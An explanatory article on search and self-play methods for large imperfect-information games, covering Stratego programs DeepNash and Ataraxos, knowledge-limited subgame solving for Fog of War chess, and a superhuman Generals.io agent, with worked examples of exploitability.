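Poker programs that search during play, such as DeepStack and ReBeL, keep a list of every hand each player might hold. In hold'em the list has 1,326 entries. In the board game Stratego it would have more than $10^{33}$, far more than all the world's computers could store. Researchers first gave up search for this reason, and later found ways to search only some of the possibilities.

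### The step that fails

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a ten-by-ten board. The players then take turns to move one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal their pieces' types. Usually the lower-ranked piece leaves the board, or both do if their ranks are equal. Whoever captures the opponent's flag wins. Each side has eight scouts, six bombs, five miners, four pieces of each of three ranks, three majors, two colonels and four single pieces, so the number of possible set-ups is

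$$\frac{40!}{8!\;6!\;5!\;(4!)^3\;3!\;2!} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{33}.$$

At the start of play in Stratego, the public state contains about $2 \times 10^{66}$ histories, one for each possible pair of set-ups, compared with 1.6 million in hold'em just after the deal.

Poker search fails here at its first step, writing down both players' ranges. The value network, CFR and the re-solving gadget all need separate numbers for every hand in those ranges.

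The list gets shorter as battles reveal pieces. If an opponent has six hidden pieces, all of different types, there are at most 720 arrangements. But a program has to play well long before that point. A program can also group the possibilities, as Kubíček and Lisý's LAMIR does, but its largest tests involved around $10^{18}$ states, a tiny fraction of the number at the start of Stratego.

DeepMind (2022) gave game length as a different reason why poker methods do not carry over to Stratego. A Stratego game often lasts hundreds of moves, while a hand of poker ends after a few bets.

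### DeepNash

DeepMind's DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues described in 2022, avoided the problem by not searching. One neural network placed the pieces and then chose the moves. It learned entirely from self-play with regularised Nash dynamics, which repeatedly solves a penalised game and makes the solution the new reference strategy. During play, DeepNash drew each move from the network's probabilities, after removing very unlikely moves and some obvious mistakes.

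In this approach, the network takes in what the player has seen, and training adjusts its move probabilities according to the results of games. It needs no list of set-ups, so any reasoning about the hidden pieces has to happen inside the network.

DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of the existing Stratego programs, the best of which had barely reached the level of a human amateur. On Gravon, an online games platform, it won 42 of 50 ranked games (84%) against people, which put it in the top three of the site's all-time ranking. With only 50 games, its true win rate against those opponents could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%.

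The Gravon games show that a network without search can beat experienced players, but not that it could beat the best. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) place DeepNash below the top human players.

DeepMind also described DeepNash as very hard to exploit, but nobody measured its exploitability. The convergence proof for regularised Nash dynamics does not cover neural networks, and Stratego is far too large for anyone to compute a best response. The poker programs Slumbot and Act1 had also done well in matches before researchers used local best response to expose their weaknesses.

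### Searching near the player's own knowledge

In 2021 Brian Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm proposed searching only the part of a public state that lies close to what the player knows. Kuhn poker is small enough to show what this leaves out. Write JQ for the deal that gives player 1 the jack and player 2 the queen, and link two deals if one of the players cannot tell them apart. The six deals then form a ring:

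$$\text{JQ} - \text{JK} - \text{QK} - \text{QJ} - \text{KJ} - \text{KQ} - \text{JQ}.$$

If player 2 holds the queen, the deal must be JQ or KQ. But if it is JQ, player 1 thinks it might be JK, and if it is JK, player 2 would think it might be QK. Following these links in both directions reaches every deal. Poker search includes all of them, because that is the smallest set that both players know they are in. Zhang and Sandholm's method, knowledge-limited subgame solving, follows only the first link or two.

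This saves almost nothing in Kuhn poker, but it makes search possible in Fog of War chess, also called dark chess. Players see their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. Because the two players see different squares, they have very little common knowledge, so the public state contains a huge number of positions. Far fewer positions fit what one player has seen.

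Kubicek and colleagues explain that the original method keeps the strategy fixed to the blueprint at the information sets on the boundary of the smaller game. A later version lets both players change their strategies everywhere in the smaller game. The narrowest form of the search starts only from the histories in the player's own information set, such as JQ and KQ.

Leaving out part of the public state removes the guarantee that re-solving will not make the strategy more exploitable. Suppose an opponent's bluff loses an average of 0.3 chips against the blueprint. The player holds one of two hands, and the program searches only for the hand it has. For each hand, the search makes the player call less often, and each reduction raises the bluff's average payoff by 0.2 chips. Either change alone would leave the bluff unprofitable, but the opponent faces both, so the bluff now wins an average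 of 0.1 chips. A search of the whole public state would avoid this by choosing the calling frequencies for both hands together.

Zhang and Sandholm proved that their method can make a strategy more exploitable than its blueprint, but showed that the method is safe if the program writes each solution back into the blueprint before solving again. Even without this precaution, exploitability fell in all their experiments on medium-sized games, so the worst case may be rare. Kubicek and colleagues note that a gadget game needs extra constraints for its safety guarantee to extend to this kind of search.

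Zhang and Sandholm (2026) used the later version in Obscuro, which they first described in 2025 and call the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess. In matches, it was significantly stronger than the previous best program and than human opponents, including the world's best. Its exploitability is unknown, and its search lacks the guarantee that would let us bound that exploitability from the quality of its blueprint.

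### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues brought search to Stratego with their program Ataraxos, which samples the opponent's possible pieces instead of listing them all. A network can represent a probability distribution over $10^{33}$ set-ups by building each one square by square. At each square, it gives a probability for each of the 12 types of piece, given the pieces already placed. The probability of a complete set-up is the product of 40 of these probabilities, and sampling one takes 40 steps.

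Ataraxos uses this idea in both its set-up network, which arranges the program's pieces, and its belief network, which predicts the opponent's hidden ones. A third network, the move network, gives a probability for each legal move and predicts whether the game will end in a win, loss or draw.

The set-up and move networks learn together by self-play. The set-up network supplies the starting positions, and the results of the games train both. Training them together improves the moves as well as the set-ups. When the researchers used random set-ups instead of learned ones, the program improved much less during training, partly because the move network learned to expect the wrong pieces.

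### Damped updates

The training method is a policy gradient with the two penalties from magnetic mirror descent, one for straying from a reference strategy and one for changing too much at once. For moves, the reference strategy picks a movable piece at random and then one of its moves. This stops scouts, which can move any distance, from getting extra weight just because they have more moves.

As training goes on, Ataraxos weakens the pull towards the reference and makes its updates smaller. The theorem for magnetic mirror descent suggests a reason to do both together, since the largest step it allows is proportional to the strength of the pull. The theorem does not apply to neural networks, but this schedule kept Ataraxos from cycling. For set-ups, the pull after 1,000 rounds of training is about an eighth as strong as at the start.

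Sokota and colleagues compare this regularisation to a reserve of energy. The program developed little if they weakened it too slowly. Weakening it too quickly brought fast improvement at first, but the program soon stopped randomising, and after that it learned little more and was often easy to exploit.

The researchers also trained the move network only on the quarter of moves with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative. This made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast. The program also learned more from each game, which the researchers could not explain. They also declared a draw after 100 moves without a battle. The website that hosted the later match allows 200, but the stricter rule produced a better player, perhaps because it discouraged aimless moves.

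Training the set-up and move networks took one week on 16 H100 graphics processors, and training the belief network took four days on four of them. The whole system cost a few thousand dollars to train. Self-play included 163 million finished games. DeepNash had used about 30 times as many games and about 500 times as much computing, measured by cost.

### One more update at each move

During a game, Ataraxos chooses each move as follows:

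1. The belief network draws a sample of the opponent's possible hidden pieces.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays on from the sampled positions, with the move network choosing for both sides.
3. It stops after a fixed number of moves and averages the move network's predictions of the result.
4. It treats these averages as if they had come from self-play and makes one more training update, which applies only to the current decision.
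5. It draws its move from the updated probabilities.

In the main match, the program sampled 1,000 lines, each 40 moves long counting both sides' moves. This took an average of 1.26 seconds per move.

The update in step 4 uses the magnetic mirror descent formula. Suppose the network gives two moves probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the search values them at 0.1 and 0.3, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. With a uniform reference, a penalty of $\alpha = 0.1$ and a step size of $\eta = 5$ (round numbers for illustration), the probabilities become about 40% and 60%. A chess program would choose the second move, but Ataraxos still plays the first about 40% of the time, so an opponent cannot rely on it playing the second.

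Like unsafe solving in poker, this search assumes that the opponent has played as Ataraxos would. The belief network learns from self-play games, so its estimates may be poor against a person who plays very differently. To reduce this risk, the researchers switched off random parts of the network during training, a common way to try to make networks more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Because the update is small, a wrong estimate also does less damage, but Kubicek and colleagues point out that the update can still increase exploitability in the worst case.

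### The match against Pim Niemeijer

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. It won 15, drew four and lost one. The researchers paid Niemeijer $1,000 to take part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

If the two had been equally strong and the games independent, the program would have had about a 1 in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. The games were not independent, however. According to *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, an online archive of the games, Niemeijer knew the program's strategy was fixed and could adapt by looking for weaknesses throughout the series. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had helped to develop DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for the program.

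Ataraxos also played 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship and won 38 of them. A version for Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces per side, won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players.

These results show that Ataraxos is much stronger than the best human players, but they provide little evidence about its exploitability. An opponent's result gives a useful lower bound on exploitability only if the opponent comes out ahead. Niemeijer averaged −0.7 points per game, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. Ataraxos's strategy could therefore be very close to equilibrium, or it could have a serious weakness that he did not find in 20 games.

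Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques in two card games. Their programs set new records in Hanabi, where all the players cooperate, and beat two leading programs at Dou Dizhu, where two players team up against a third. Exploitability in the two-player zero-sum sense does not apply to Hanabi, because the players have no opponent.

### More than one update

A single small update also limits how much search can improve a move. Kubicek and colleagues' test-time reinforcement learning, from August 2026, makes many updates and uses sample games in place of the re-solving gadget.

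The program starts each sample game from a position drawn in proportion to the probability that chance and its own earlier play would lead there. A small temporary network then gives the probabilities that the opponent stops or plays on. As in Libratus, the payoff for stopping is an estimate. Here it is an estimate of what the opponent would earn if both sides followed the blueprint. To learn the value of playing on, the program plays the game to the end with its current strategy. It then updates both networks, giving less weight to positions where the opponent would probably have stopped.

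The program has to start each new round of training from the previous round's network. If it restarted from the original network, its values and sampled positions would no longer match the strategy it had been playing.

Besides their bound on exploitability with a fixed magnet, Kubicek and colleagues proved a limit on how far training can move the strategy. If the magnet's exploitability is $\varepsilon$ and the penalty has strength $\alpha$, the two players' total divergence from the magnet is at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 1$, the probability of a choice that the magnet makes half the time can rise to at most about 57%. This limit holds whether the search covers the whole public state or only the player's own information set. It applies only to the game being solved, so small changes in separate searches can still add up to a larger weakness in the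 full game, as in the example with the two hands.

The program's win rate of over 80% in Battleship shows that training during play helped against opponents that did not do so, but it does not measure how much a best response would win against the program.

### Generals.io

In 2026 a program became the strongest player of Generals.io, another large game, without using search or a belief network. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, by Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), describes the program. Generals.io is an online strategy game played on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each player owns some of the cells, which produce armies, and sees only those cells and their neighbours. Both players move at the same time every half second, and the first to capture the enemy's base, called the general, wins. A public scoreboard shows each player's total land and troops.

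The agent learned with PPO and an entropy bonus, playing only against its current self. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. At first this gave it almost nothing to learn from, because a player making random moves hardly ever finds the enemy general. So the researchers began with the two generals two to six cells apart and moved them further apart as the agent improved. The final training run took seven days on four graphics processors.

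The network seems to have learned to track the hidden general on its own. The researchers examined one of its attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input influence a calculation. After the players had met but before the agent had seen the general, this head focused most strongly on the correct three-by-three block of cells 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. This does not prove that the agent used the information to choose its moves.

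The agent played with a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, as Ataraxos also does. From round 4,000 on, the averaged network was stronger than the latest one in every comparison, by an average of 65 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. This resembles the averaging in fictitious play and CFR, but the theorems for those methods concern averages of strategies. Averaging a network's parameters generally produces a different strategy from averaging the strategies themselves, and there is no proof that it approaches an equilibrium.

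Straka and colleagues also tested Ataraxos's rule of training only on the moves with the largest advantages. After 24 hours, the agents that used it were 150 to 250 Elo points stronger than those that trained on every move. Both groups learned equally fast per move played, so in this game the benefit came only from saving time.

The agent finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the game's public ladder. The table gives some of its results. Mithraaaa and shimatetsu are the two strongest human players, and their records run to 20 September 2026. Human.exe follows hand-written rules, and zero v3 is an earlier learned program.

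| Opponent | Wins | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithraaaa | 189 | 67 | 74% |
| shimatetsu | 32 | 18 | 64% |
| All human players in the trial | 877 | 192 | 82% |
| Human.exe | 13 | 0 | 100% |
| zero v3 | 22 | 1 | 96% |

The agent's record against Mithraaaa leaves no real doubt that it was the stronger player. Its record against shimatetsu is less conclusive, because an equally strong player would do at least as well in 50 games about 3% of the time. Some of the agent's advantage may also come from speed. It makes a considered move every half second without tiring, which is difficult for a person over a long game.

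Straka and colleagues call the agent superhuman because it led the rankings and beat the two strongest human players, but they did not measure how far it is from equilibrium. Mithraaaa won about a quarter of 256 games against it, but a program trained specifically to beat this fixed network might win far more.
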